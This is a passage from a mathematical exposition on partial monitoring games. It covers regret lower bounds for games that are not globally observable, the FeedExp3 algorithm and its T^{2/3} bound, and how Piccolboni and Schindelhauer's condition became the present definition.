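Neighbouring actions always have such a p. Their cells share a boundary of dimension M − 2. If some outcome y had probability zero everywhere on that boundary, the boundary would lie in the face of distributions that give y probability zero, which also has dimension M − 2. Ties are defined by a linear equation, so i and j would tie on the whole face, and their loss vectors would differ only in the entry for y. One action would then be better whenever y had positive probability, so the other could not have a cell of full dimension. This is impossible because neighbours are Pareto-optimal. So for each outcome, the boundary contains a distribution that gives it positive probability. The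 average of these M distributions gives every outcome positive probability, and it lies on the boundary because the boundary is convex.

Now define

p⁺ = p + εw and p⁻ = p − εw.

Both are probability distributions as long as ε is no larger than p_y/|w_y| for any outcome y with w_y ≠ 0. For every action k,

S_k p⁺ = S_k p + ε S_k w = S_k p = S_k p⁻,

so each action produces its symbols with the same frequencies under both distributions. But i and j tie under p, so the shift decides which is better. Under p⁺, action i loses ε more per round than j on average. Under p⁻, it loses ε less.

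### No strategy does well under both

Suppose the opponent draws outcomes independently, either all from p⁺ or all from p⁻. The learner chooses its first action before seeing any symbols, and whatever it chooses, the first symbol has the same distribution in both cases. The learner's second action therefore has the same distribution too, and by induction so does the whole record of actions and symbols. It follows that n_k, the expected number of times the learner plays action k, is the same under p⁺ and p⁻. The n_k sum to T.

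The learner might still hope to find some third action that is good under both distributions. To rule this out, compare an arbitrary action k with j under p⁺ and with i under p⁻, and add the two differences in expected loss:

⟨ℓ_k − ℓ_j, p⁺⟩ + ⟨ℓ_k − ℓ_i, p⁻⟩ = ⟨ℓ_k − ℓ_j, p⟩ + ⟨ℓ_k − ℓ_i, p⟩ + ε⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, w⟩ ≥ ε.

The shift changes the expected loss of k by opposite amounts under p⁺ and p⁻, so the two changes cancel. The two terms with p can't be negative, because i and j are optimal under p. The last term is ε, because w was scaled to make the inner product 1.

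The best action under each distribution is at least as good as the one used in this comparison, so the excess losses of k over the best action also add up to at least ε. If we multiply by n_k and sum over all actions, we find that the regrets under p⁺ and p⁻ add up to at least εT, so at least one of them is εT/2 or more.

### From random outcomes to a fixed sequence

The minimax regret is defined by fixed sequences of outcomes, not random ones. Suppose the learner's regret is at least εT/2 when the outcomes come from p⁺. Its expected regret against the best action in hindsight is then at least as large, because that benchmark is harder to match. This expected regret is an average over all M^T possible sequences, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the learner's expected regret is at least εT/2 on some fixed sequence. Lattimore and Szepesvári take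 the same step in a related proof and cite it as Yao's minimax principle, after a 1977 paper by Andrew Yao.

Every strategy has such a sequence, so the minimax regret is at least εT/2. It also grows at most linearly in T, because the loss in each round is bounded.

The bad sequence depends on the learner's strategy, because for any sequence, some learner always plays the action that is best for that sequence. The opponent in the definition of minimax regret may know the strategy, though not the learner's random draws, so it can choose a sequence that is bad for that strategy.

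The proof covers any rule that turns past actions and symbols into probabilities for the next action, even one that no computer could carry out in a reasonable time. The learner may even know p⁺ and p⁻ in advance, but not which one the opponent is using. More rounds don't help, because the symbol frequencies are exactly the same under p⁺ and p⁻, and ε doesn't depend on T.

Regret can be linear even if the opponent is not hostile and draws outcomes from one fixed distribution, regardless of what the learner does. In the classification by Bartók and colleagues, games that are not globally observable therefore have linear minimax regret against both stochastic and adversarial opponents.

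### The game with losses from 1 to 6

In the game with losses from 1 to 6, action 1's loss is the outcome's number and action 2's loss is seven minus that number. Neither action's feedback distinguishes outcome 5 from outcome 6. Under the uniform distribution p, the average outcome is 3.5, so both actions have an expected loss of 3.5. Moving a probability of 1/6 from outcome 6 to outcome 5 gives p⁺, and moving it from 5 to 6 instead gives p⁻.

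| Distribution | Outcomes 1 to 4 | Outcome 5 | Outcome 6 | Expected loss of action 1 | Expected loss of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/6 each | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| p⁺ | 1/6 each | 1/3 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| p⁻ | 1/6 each | 0 | 1/3 | 3.67 | 3.33 |

Under all three distributions, the learner sees the shared symbol z a third of the time and each of the other four symbols a sixth of the time. Shifting probability along w = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) changes the loss difference by 2 per unit moved, so moving 1/6 creates a gap of 1/3 per round. This gap is the ε of the general proof, where w is halved.

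If the learner plays action 1 in a fraction f of the rounds on average, its regret is (1 − f)T/3 under p⁺ and fT/3 under p⁻. The larger of the two is smallest at f = 1/2, where both equal T/6. So on some sequence, every strategy has regret of at least T/6, which is about 167,000 over a million rounds. If the losses were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound would be T/30.

Adding a safe action, such as one that always loses 3.5, wouldn't help the learner. Its excess loss would be 1/6 under each distribution, which the learner already gets by playing the two original actions equally often. Hedging spreads the excess loss evenly across the two distributions but doesn't reduce the total.

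The uniform distribution makes the arithmetic easy, but other distributions are worse for the learner. For this w, only outcomes 5 and 6 need positive probability. If outcome 1 has probability 4/9 and outcomes 5 and 6 have 5/18 each, the average is still 3.5, but the opponent can move probability 5/18 instead of 1/6. The gap grows to 5/9, and the bound rises from about 0.17T to about 0.28T.

The opponent must keep the order of the outcomes unpredictable. If it repeated the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, the learner could recognise the pattern in the symbols, play action 1 on the first three outcomes of each cycle and action 2 on the rest, and do better than either constant action. The learner still couldn't tell whether z stood for 5 or 6, but action 2 is better on both.

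Regret in a hopeless game grows linearly with the number of rounds, but it can still be small. If action 2's loss on outcome 6 were 3.001 instead of 1, the game would still be hopeless, but moving probability between outcomes 5 and 6 would change the loss difference by only 0.001 per unit. If the opponent put a probability of about 0.31 on each of outcomes 5 and 6 and the rest on outcome 1, the proof would guarantee a regret of only about 156 over a million rounds. Over a limited horizon, such a game may be no worse in practice than a globally observable one.

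### Hopeless without look-alike outcomes

A game can be hopeless even if every pair of outcomes looks different under at least one action. For example, suppose each outcome consists of two bits. Action 1 reveals the first bit and incurs a loss of 1 if the bits differ. Action 2 reveals the second bit and incurs a loss of 1 if they are equal.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
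| Loss of action 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feedback of action 1 | a | a | b | b |
| Feedback of action 2 | a | b | a | b |

Suppose the opponent draws 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. The bits always agree, so action 1 never loses and action 2 always does. If the opponent instead draws 01 or 10 with probability 1/2 each, the bits never agree, so action 1 always loses and action 2 never does. In both cases, each bit on its own is a fair coin toss, so the learner sees a and b with equal probability whichever action it plays and can't tell the cases apart. Its regret is therefore at least T/2 in one of them, as in matching pennies in the dark.

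The learner has plenty of data on each bit, but it never sees both bits of the same outcome. This is like trying to find out whether taller people are heavier from a list of heights and a separate list of weights, with no names on either. The learner could find out how the bits are related if it saw both symbols in the same round, but the rules allow only one action per round.

### The original proof

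Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved the lower bound with the same construction. They start from a game in which their algorithm can't estimate the losses it needs. Since the cells are connected through shared boundaries, they show that the loss difference of some neighbouring pair lies outside the span of the signals. They then choose a point p in the interior of that pair's shared boundary and move from it in both directions along an invisible shift that changes the loss difference. The two resulting distributions, they write, are "indistinguishable from the point of view of any algorithm" but have different optimal actions.

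Their proof ends with the regret from choosing wrongly between these two actions. It doesn't explain why no third action can help, why there is room to move from p in both directions, or how the loss from one wrong choice adds up over T rounds. The sum of excess losses, the argument about faces and the induction over rounds supply these steps.

In their abstract, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer say there is a sequence on which every algorithm has linear regret "with probability at least 1/2". This can't be true of one fixed sequence, since an algorithm that always plays the best action for that sequence has no regret on it. Their theorem is instead about an adversarial strategy, which can be random. For example, the opponent can toss a fair coin once to choose between p⁺ and p⁻ and then draw all its outcomes from the chosen distribution.

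The probability of 1/2 comes from this coin. For any record of the learner's actions and observed symbols, the excess losses of those actions under p⁺ and under p⁻ add up to at least εT, so they are at least εT/2 under at least one of the two distributions. The record contains no information about the coin, so the opponent is using that distribution with probability at least 1/2. The actual regret also depends on which outcomes are drawn, but this variation is only of order √T, too small to cancel a linear loss when T is large.

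With these two distributions, the guaranteed probability of linear regret can't be much above 1/2, because a learner that plays i forever has an even chance of having picked the better action, and in that case its regret is not linear. Hannan consistency requires the average regret to vanish with probability one, so an even chance of avoiding linear regret isn't enough, and no strategy for such a game is Hannan consistent.

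### Why bandit games are different

Lower bounds for bandit games also use two distributions with different best actions, but there the learner can eventually tell the distributions apart. The opponent therefore has to compromise on the gap between the actions' expected losses, because a larger gap adds more regret per round but is detected sooner.

Consider a spam filter that learns the true label of every email, where the share of spam is either 51% or 49%. Guessing the less common label loses 0.02 more per email on average than guessing the more common one. After 10,000 emails, the label seen most often is the right guess with a probability of about 98%, and even a filter that had guessed the wrong label every time would have lost only about 200 more than necessary. A filter that never sees a label can't tell which case it is in, so in one of the two cases it loses at least 0.01 more per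 email on average than necessary. That comes to at least 10,000 over a million emails, and it keeps growing with the number of emails.

Relative entropy makes this comparison exact. It measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Lattimore and Szepesvári use it in their lower bound for games that are globally but not locally observable. They calculate the relative entropy D between the learner's records in the two cases by multiplying each action's expected number of plays by the relative entropy between its two symbol distributions, then summing over the actions. They also use the fact that, for any event, the probability that it happens in one case plus the probability that it doesn't happen in the other is at least ½e^(−D).

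Apply this to two actions whose expected losses differ by Δ, in opposite directions in the two cases. Let the event be that the learner plays the first action in at least half of the rounds, and start with the case in which that action is worse. If the event happens there, the learner loses at least TΔ/2 more than necessary. If it fails to happen in the other case, the same is true. The two regrets therefore add up to at least

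(TΔ/4) e^(−D).

In a bandit game, D is at most of order TΔ² when the opponent uses two nearby distributions that give every outcome positive probability. If Δ stays fixed as T grows, the exponential factor can shrink so fast that the bound becomes useless. The opponent's best choice is Δ of order 1/√T, which keeps D bounded and gives a regret of order √T. In a hopeless game, D is zero for every T, so the opponent can keep the gap at ε however long the game lasts.

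Antos and colleagues note that the best possible regret for bandits with N actions and losses between 0 and 1 is of order √(TN), so regret per round shrinks in proportion to √(N/T) as T grows. In a hopeless game, regret per round on the worst sequence is at least ε/2, however large T is.

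## Why is the condition enough for sublinear regret?

In a globally observable game, the learner can estimate how the actions compare without ever seeing a loss. But the estimates are noisy, and collecting them can add to the regret, because the most informative action may be a bad one. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved the positive half of their theorem with an algorithm called FeedExp3, which keeps the combined regret from noise and exploration below any fixed fraction of T once T is large enough.

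### An unbiased estimate of every loss

FeedExp3 works with numbers, so the learner first replaces each feedback symbol with a number between −1 and 1. Equal symbols in a row of H must get equal numbers, but otherwise the learner is free to choose. Let h(i, y) be the number that replaces H(i, y), and let H now stand for the matrix of these numbers. The algorithm needs an N × N matrix K such that L = KH, or, written out,

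L(i, y) = Σ_j k(i, j) h(j, y) for every action i and outcome y.

Every loss vector is then a linear combination of the rows of H. This requirement is stricter than global observability, and some globally observable games meet it only after the learner converts their matrices.

Suppose the learner draws its action I_t with positive probabilities π_1, …, π_N, and the outcome is J_t. It then estimates the loss of action i as

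ℓ̂_i = k(i, I_t) · h(I_t, J_t) / π_{I_t}.

The learner knows K and the probabilities, and it has just seen h(I_t, J_t), so it can compute this number for all N actions, including those it didn't play. As with the estimates from scores, the probabilities cancel in the average over the learner's random draw:

E[ℓ̂_i] = Σ_j π_j · k(i, j) h(j, J_t) / π_j = Σ_j k(i, j) h(j, J_t) = L(i, J_t).

The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever outcome the opponent chooses, even if that choice depends on earlier rounds, as long as the opponent can't see the current draw.

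In a bandit game, H = L and K is the identity matrix. The estimate is then the observed loss divided by its probability for the action played, and zero for all others. In the game with three prices, let 1 stand for a buyer who accepts and 0 for one who refuses. The rows of H are (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and the loss vector of price 2, for example, is

(2, 0, 1) = 2·(1, 1, 1) − 2·(0, 1, 1) + 1·(0, 0, 1).

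The second row of K is therefore (2, −2, 1). The same method works for any losses, because this H is invertible and the learner can take K = LH⁻¹. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's bandwidth problem has the same kind of feedback.

### The label-efficient game

If asking incurs a loss of c = 1 in the spam game, the filter loses as much by asking as by guessing wrong. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat this game as a form of label-efficient prediction, in which a learner must learn from few labels. The feedback can be coded as numbers, for example 1 and 1/2 for the two answers to a question, and 1/4 for the uninformative symbol that follows a guess.

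| Action | Loss if spam, not spam | Number if spam, not spam | Row of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| "don't know" | 1, 1 | 1, 1/2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| "not spam" | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 2, −2, −2 |
| "spam" | 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | −2, 4, 4 |

Multiplying out K times H gives back the losses:

- "don't know": 2·(1/4, 1/4) + 2·(1/4, 1/4) = (1, 1)
- "not spam": 2·(1, 1/2) − 2·(1/4, 1/4) − 2·(1/4, 1/4) = (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0)
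- "spam": −2·(1, 1/2) + 4·(1/4, 1/4) + 4·(1/4, 1/4) = (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

Now suppose the filter asks with probability 0.1 and makes each guess with probability 0.45, and the email is spam. Its estimates depend on what it happened to do:

| What the filter does | Probability | Estimated loss of "don't know" | Estimated loss of "not spam" | Estimated loss of "spam" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
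| guesses | 0.9 | 1.11 | −1.11 | 2.22 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averages equal the true losses, but the individual estimates range from −20 to 20, while every real loss is between 0 and 1. If the filter asked with probability 0.01, they would range from −200 to 200. A guess reveals nothing about the email, so the numbers in its row would be the same if the email were legitimate, and they are there only to make the averages correct.

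### Exponential weights and forced exploration

FeedExp3 adds up the estimates for each action. Let Λ_i be the estimated total loss of action i so far. In each round, the learner computes

ρ_i = e^(−ηΛ_i) / Σ_j e^(−ηΛ_j) and π_i = (1 − γ)ρ_i + γ/N,

draws its action from π, and updates the totals with the new estimates. The two parameters, η and γ, are small positive numbers.

The formula for ρ is the exponential weights rule, a standard method for games with full information. It favours actions that seem to have done well but doesn't commit to any of them. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, an action whose estimated total loss is 20 lower than another's gets e² ≈ 7.4 times its weight. If η is too large, a few unlucky estimates can push the learner towards the wrong action, and if η is too small, the learner takes too long to move away from a bad one.

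The term γ/N forces the learner to explore. In a fraction γ of the rounds, on average, the learner ignores its estimates and picks an action uniformly at random. Without this term, exponential weights would give an action less and less weight as its losses accumulated. That is appropriate with full information, but in the label-efficient game, asking is the only source of information and always has the maximum loss. The probability of asking would fall towards zero, and the estimates, which divide by it, would become extremely noisy.

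The learner also has to explore throughout the game, not only at the start. Suppose the first third of the emails are legitimate and the rest are spam. A filter that stopped asking after a few hundred emails would keep answering "not spam" and lose about 2T/3. Always answering "spam" loses T/3, so the filter's regret would be about T/3. FeedExp3 avoids this by spreading its exploration at random over the whole game.

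### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

A rough calculation gives the right exponent. Exploring for m rounds adds at most m to the learner's regret. An average of m noisy observations typically has an error of order 1/√m, so relying on the estimates can add about T/√m over the whole game. The sum m + T/√m is smallest when m is of order T^{2/3}, and its value is then also of order T^{2/3}. Over a million rounds, that means roughly 10,000 rounds of exploration and a regret of similar size.

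The proof for FeedExp3 replaces this with a bound that holds on every sequence of outcomes. Assume the losses lie between 0 and 1, and let k\* be the larger of 1 and the largest absolute value in K. The proof tracks Z_t = Σ_i e^(−ηΛ_i), computed after round t. Here Z_0 = N, and Z_T is at least e^(−ηΛ_b) for any action b, because that is one of the positive terms in the sum. In each round, the ratio Z_t/Z_{t−1} is the average of e^(−ηℓ̂_i) under the weights ρ.

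As long as no |ηℓ̂_i| exceeds 1, the inequalities e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x² and ln(1 + x) ≤ x give

ln(Z_t/Z_{t−1}) ≤ −η Σ_i ρ_i ℓ̂_i + η² Σ_i ρ_i ℓ̂_i².

Summing over all rounds and comparing with the lower bound on Z_T yields

Σ_t Σ_i ρ_i ℓ̂_i − Λ_b ≤ (ln N)/η + η Σ_t Σ_i ρ_i ℓ̂_i².

Now take expectations. The estimates are unbiased, so the left side becomes the expected loss from playing according to ρ minus the total loss of b. On the right, the mean square of an estimate is

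E[ℓ̂_i²] = Σ_j k(i, j)² h(j, J_t)² / π_j ≤ N²k\*²/γ,

because the sum has N terms and no π_j is smaller than γ/N. The learner actually plays π and not ρ, which costs at most another γ per round. Altogether,

expected regret ≤ γT + (ln N)/η + ηT·N²k\*²/γ.

The term γT is the cost of exploration, (ln N)/η is the cost of learning slowly, and ηT·N²k\*²/γ is the cost of noise. More exploration reduces the noise, and a lower learning rate makes the noise less harmful but slows learning. The best choice is γ = (Nk\*)^{2/3}((ln N)/T)^{1/3} and η = (ln N)/(γT), which makes each term equal to γT. The bound is then

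3 (Nk\*T)^{2/3} (ln N)^{1/3}.

With this choice, the condition |ηℓ̂_i| ≤ 1 holds for every T ≥ 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a slightly sharper inequality for the exponential, which lowers the constant by about a tenth.

In the label-efficient game with the K above, N = 3 and k\* = 4. Over a million emails, their bound is about 145,000, or 0.145 per email, and over a billion emails it is 0.0145 per email. Part of this comes from an awkward choice of numbers. If the answers to a question are encoded as 1 and −1 and the uninformative symbol as 1, there is a K with no entry larger than 1/2. For example, the loss vector of "not spam" is

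(1, 0) = ½·(1, −1) + ¼·(1, 1) + ¼·(1, 1).

Then k\* = 1, and the bound for a million emails falls to about 58,000.

### The original bound of order T^{3/4}

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved a weaker bound, of order T^{3/4}(ln T)^{1/2}, for essentially the same algorithm. Their analysis starts from a regret guarantee of order √T for full-information games with losses between 0 and 1. The estimated losses can fall outside this range, so the analysis divides them by the width of their own range, which is of order 1/γ. Undoing this rescaling multiplies the regret by 1/γ. Up to logarithms and constants, the total regret is at most γT + √T/γ. This bound is smallest when γ is of order T^{−1/4}, which makes it of order T^{3/4}.

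This argument allows every estimate to be as large as 1/γ in every round. But estimates of that size come only from actions that the learner plays with probability of order γ, so the mean square is of order 1/γ rather than 1/γ². Using the mean square replaces √T/γ with √(T/γ), and balancing this against γT gives regret of order T^{2/3}. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this rate in 2006 for every game that has a Hannan-consistent strategy.

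### Loss differences are enough

The same algorithm works under global observability even when no K exists, because exponential weights depend only on loss differences. Subtracting the same number from every Λ_i multiplies every e^(−ηΛ_i) by the same factor, which cancels in ρ. The learner can therefore pick one Pareto-optimal action r as a reference and estimate the difference between each other action's loss and r's.

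Global observability provides scores for comparing neighbours. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, add up these scores along a path of neighbours from each Pareto-optimal action i to r. The result is a single set of scores v_i such that

Σ_j v_i(j, H(j, y)) = L(i, y) − L(r, y) for every outcome y.

Dividing the observed score by the probability of the action played again gives an unbiased estimate, this time of L(i, J_t) − L(r, J_t).

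Exponential weights then need to run only over the Pareto-optimal actions, since one of these is always among the best in hindsight. The forced exploration must still cover all N actions, because a dominated or degenerate action may be the only one that gives the necessary feedback. The rest of the proof is the same, except that the largest score replaces k\*. Every finite globally observable game therefore has regret of order at most T^{2/3}.

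Uniform exploration is simple but often wasteful. Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm instead chooses how to explore in each round by solving a convex optimisation problem. They illustrate this with the spam game at c = 1/4. Suppose exponential weights give each guess a probability of 0.3. Shifting all 0.6 to "don't know" lowers the expected loss by 0.15, whether or not the email is spam, because one of the two guesses is always wrong. It also produces more labels. When c = 1, "don't know" is never better than guessing, so the filter has to accept extra loss to get labels.

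### A guarantee for the regret that occurs

A bound on expected regret leaves room for rare disasters. A strategy could have a regret of T/10 with a probability of order T^{−1/3} and still have expected regret of order T^{2/3}. Hannan consistency concerns the regret that actually occurs, so it needs a stronger guarantee. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with slightly different values of η and γ, the regret is at most

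10 (Nk\*T)^{2/3} (ln N)^{1/3} √(ln(2(N + 3)/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, once T passes a small threshold that depends on δ. This holds even if the opponent reacts to the learner's past actions.

The main difficulty is that the estimated totals Λ_i may drift away from the true totals. The errors in different rounds aren't independent, because past feedback affects the learner's choice probabilities. But each error has mean zero given the past, so their running sum is a martingale, and its deviations obey bounds much like those for sums of independent errors. Here the drift is of order √(T/γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. Since γ is of order T^{−1/3}, the drift is again of order T^{2/3} and doesn't change the exponent in the regret bound.

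The constants are large. In the label-efficient game with k\* = 4 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 144·T^{2/3}, which exceeds T and is therefore trivial for games shorter than about three million emails. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi get a much better bound with a strategy designed for games in which one action reveals the outcome. It asks with a small fixed probability, follows exponential weights otherwise, and updates its estimates only when it has asked. With 99% probability, it asks about at most 48,000 of a million emails and has a regret of at most about 0.15 per email. Its regret bound also grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, because it doesn't explore with uninformative ones.

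These guarantees hold for a fixed T, but Hannan consistency concerns endless play. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi leave the extension as an exercise. One solution is to play in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and restart the algorithm in each block with new values of η and γ. A union bound makes the guarantee hold simultaneously at every round of a block, with an extra logarithmic factor. If the learner chooses failure probabilities with a finite sum over all blocks, then with probability one the guarantee fails in only finitely many blocks, and the average regret tends to zero.

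### No strategy does better in the label-efficient game

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer left open whether every game that isn't hopeless allows regret of order √T, as bandit games do. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the label-efficient game doesn't. For any T ≥ 8, every strategy for that game has an average regret of at least T^{−1/3}/5 on some sequence, which is a total of at least 2,000 over a million emails.

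The reason is that getting information adds loss. Suppose the opponent draws each email independently, and the probability of spam is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Guessing the more common label has an expected loss of 1/2 − ε, guessing the other label loses 2ε more, and asking loses 1/2 + ε more. The filter needs about 1/ε² labels to tell the two cases apart. It can ask for them, which adds regret on the order of 1/ε², or do without them and incur regret on the order of εT. The opponent does best by making these equal, so it chooses ε of order T^{−1/3}. The filter's regret is then on the order of T^{2/3} whether or not it asks for the labels.

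Let m be the expected number of questions the filter asks, or the smaller of the two expectations if they differ between the cases. Only the answers to these questions can distinguish the cases, and each answer adds about 8ε² to the relative entropy between the filter's records in the two cases. Pinsker's inequality bounds a difference in probability by the square root of half the relative entropy, so the probability of guessing "spam" in any given round differs between the cases by at most about 2ε√m.

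A guess of "spam" is the wrong policy in one case and a guess of "not spam" is the wrong policy in the other. If the filter behaves almost identically in both, its wrong guesses must therefore add up to almost T over the two cases. More exactly, they add up to at least T − m − 2εT√m. Each costs 2ε, so the average of the two regrets is at least about

m/2 + εT(1 − 2ε√m).

With ε = T^{−1/3}/2, this is smallest at m = T^{2/3}/4, where it equals (3/8)T^{2/3}. Since T ≥ 8, ε is at most 1/4, so the approximation of the relative entropy is off by at most a tenth. The exact result is still above 0.36·T^{2/3}, more than the bound requires. As in the proof for hopeless games, since the regret is this large on average over random sequences, it is at least as large on some fixed sequence.

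The argument works for any c above 1/2, with a smaller constant, because asking then always incurs at least c − 1/2 more loss than the better guess. But it depends on the opponent choosing ε to suit T. If the share of spam stayed at 60%, a filter would need only on the order of ln T labels to be almost certain which guess was better. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* and similar papers therefore present work towards a single algorithm that does well against both kinds of opponent. For globally observable games, *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* gave the first such algorithm with regret of order ln T against a stochastic opponent.

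Against a stochastic opponent, simple exploration can also achieve regret of the optimal order T^{2/3}. Balagopalan and colleagues prove this for games in which the learner sees side information, such as the text of an email, before each round. Their method for globally observable games uses an ε-greedy rule, which usually plays the action that looks best under the current estimate and occasionally explores. Earlier methods with the same guarantee for general prediction models had to solve a minimax problem in each round, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

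### The gap theorem

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi combine the upper bound with the linear lower bound for hopeless games into a gap theorem, which says that if a game has any Hannan-consistent strategy, it has one whose average regret vanishes at rate T^{−1/3}. A game without global observability has linear regret, so it has no Hannan-consistent strategy. A game with global observability has a strategy with regret of order T^{2/3}. No finite game therefore has a minimax regret that grows at a rate between T^{2/3} and T, such as T^{0.9} or T/ln T. Some globally observable games allow lower regret, such as √T in bandit games, but the label-efficient game shows that T^{2/3} is the best rate that holds for every globally observable game.

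The rate applies to each game separately, and the constant can differ enormously between games. The bound on average regret is proportional to (k\*)^{2/3}T^{−1/3}, so if k\* doubles, the learner needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If a game requires scores in the thousands, its bound may be useless for millions of rounds, even though its average regret tends to zero.

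## How did the original condition become the present definition?

In 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer stated the condition that FeedExp3 needs, which is that some matrix K satisfies L = KH. This makes the loss matrix a linear image of the feedback matrix. Unlike the present definition, the condition doesn't refer to spans or neighbours. Taken literally, it rules out many games that are easy to learn, so Piccolboni and Schindelhauer wrote a procedure, the General Algorithm, that rewrites both matrices before looking for K. Working through the rewriting by hand leads almost directly to the present definition.

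### Symbols have no natural values

FeedExp3 multiplies the feedback by entries of K, so the feedback must be numerical. But whoever writes down the game chooses the numbers, and a bad choice can leave no K that works. In the game with three prices, coding "accepts" as 1 and "refuses" as 0 gives an invertible H. Swapping the two codes changes neither the buyers nor the seller's information, but H then has the rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Every row of KH now ends in 0, while the loss vector of price 1 is (0, 1, 2), so no K works.

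Piccolboni and Schindelhauer encountered this in their bandwidth problem and again with full information. If every action reveals the outcome, it seems natural to code outcome y as the number y. Every row of H is then (1, 2, …, M), so H has rank 1 and can produce only very special loss matrices, and the game fails the test even though its feedback is the best possible.

For some games, every choice of numbers fails. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave an example in 2006 with three actions, of which only one reveals the outcome:

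| Action | Loss on outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Feedback on outcomes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | a, b, c |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | d, d, d |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | e, e, e |

Whatever numbers replace the letters, the second and third rows of H are multiples of (1, 1, 1), so H has rank at most 2, and so does KH. But L is the identity matrix, which has rank 3, so no K satisfies KH = L. The learner still has all the information it needs, because it can occasionally play action 1 and see the outcome.

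The solution is to copy each action once for every symbol it can produce. Each copy has the same losses as the original, but its feedback is 1 if its symbol appears and 0 if it doesn't. To play a copy, the learner plays the original action and checks whether that symbol appeared. In the example, action 1 becomes three copies with feedback (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These rows span all vectors with three entries, so K now exists whatever the losses are.

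No encoding can do better than these copies, because any row an encoding could produce is a linear combination of the copies' rows. For example, if the letters a, b and c become the numbers x, y and z, the row for action 1 is x(1, 0, 0) + y(0, 1, 0) + z(0, 0, 1). The same holds for every action. The rows of an action's copies are exactly the rows of its signal matrix.

There can be as many as NM copies, and they worsen FeedExp3's regret bound, which grows with the number of actions. The General Algorithm therefore keeps a copy only if its row enlarges the span, or if the original action would otherwise have no copy left. In the example, it keeps five copies if it starts with action 1 and four if it starts with action 2. Copies are unnecessary in later definitions because an action can have a separate score for each of its symbols.

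### Only differences matter

Even with the copies, L = KH can be too strong a condition, because it requires an estimate of every loss. In the game with losses 0, 1, 10 and 11, the copies have the feedback rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Every linear combination of these rows has equal first and third entries, but action 1 loses 0 on the first outcome and 10 on the third. So no K satisfies L = KH, even though the learner can track its regret exactly.

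Subtracting the same vector from every row of L doesn't change the regret, so the learner can look for a vector for which K exists. Here, subtracting the loss vector of action 1 changes the rows to (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The latter is the first feedback row minus the second.

There are infinitely many vectors to choose from, but Piccolboni and Schindelhauer show that the learner needs to try only one. Suppose that subtracting some vector x works, so that every ℓ_i − x is in the span of the feedback rows. For any action r, the span then also contains

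(ℓ_i − x) − (ℓ_r − x) = ℓ_i − ℓ_r.

Subtracting ℓ_r therefore works too. If it doesn't work, neither does any other vector.

### Actions that are never worth choosing

The last obstacle comes from actions that a learner would play only for their feedback. For example, a spam filter can ask a colleague whether an email is spam, but showing the colleague a confidential email does extra harm.

| Action | Loss if spam, ordinary, confidential | Feedback if spam, ordinary, confidential |
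|---|---|---|
| "spam" | 0, 1, 1 | a, a, a |
| "not spam" | 1, 0, 0 | a, a, a |
| ask the colleague | 1, 1, 2 | a, b, b |

Asking always loses at least 1, while the better of the two guesses loses at most 1/2 on average, so asking is dominated. The signals are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). All combinations of these have equal second and third entries, because no action lets the filter distinguish ordinary from confidential email. The loss of asking differs between the two kinds of email. Subtracting the loss vector of "spam" gives (1, 0, 1), whose second and third entries are still unequal, so no K exists.

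If the dominated action, asking the colleague, were deleted, the filter would have only its two guesses, and that game is hopeless. The filter needs the colleague's answers, but it doesn't need to estimate how much it loses by asking.

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer call actions like this "non-exploitable". Their definition first covers actions that are never optimal. They then extend it to actions whose cells have no interior, after proving that wherever such an action is optimal, some action with a full-dimensional cell is equally good. In present terms, the non-exploitable actions are the dominated and degenerate ones.

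The General Algorithm keeps these actions but replaces their losses. After the subtraction, it raises every entry in a non-exploitable action's loss vector to the vector's largest entry. For asking, (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1). The signals of any action add up to the all-ones vector, so a constant vector can always be written as a combination of them. The loss vector of "not spam" is now (1, −1, −1), which equals (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 1), and that of "spam" is zero, so K exists.

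The learner now works with a rewritten game, in which its losses are never lower than in the real one. The benchmark is the same in both games, because some Pareto-optimal action is always among the best in hindsight and the algorithm hasn't raised that action's losses. A bound on the regret in the rewritten game therefore also holds in the real one.

### From a procedure to a formula

Together, the steps turn the search for K into a condition on the original game. The algorithm subtracts the loss vector of an action r whose cell is full-dimensional, which makes r Pareto-optimal. The rewritten loss matrix has the row ℓ_i − ℓ_r for each Pareto-optimal action i and a constant row for each other action. The rows of the rewritten feedback matrix span the same space as the rows of S_1, …, S_N.

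A matrix K exists exactly when every row of the rewritten loss matrix is in that span. The constant rows always are. What remains is the requirement that

ℓ_i − ℓ_r is in the span of the rows of S_1, …, S_N for every Pareto-optimal action i.

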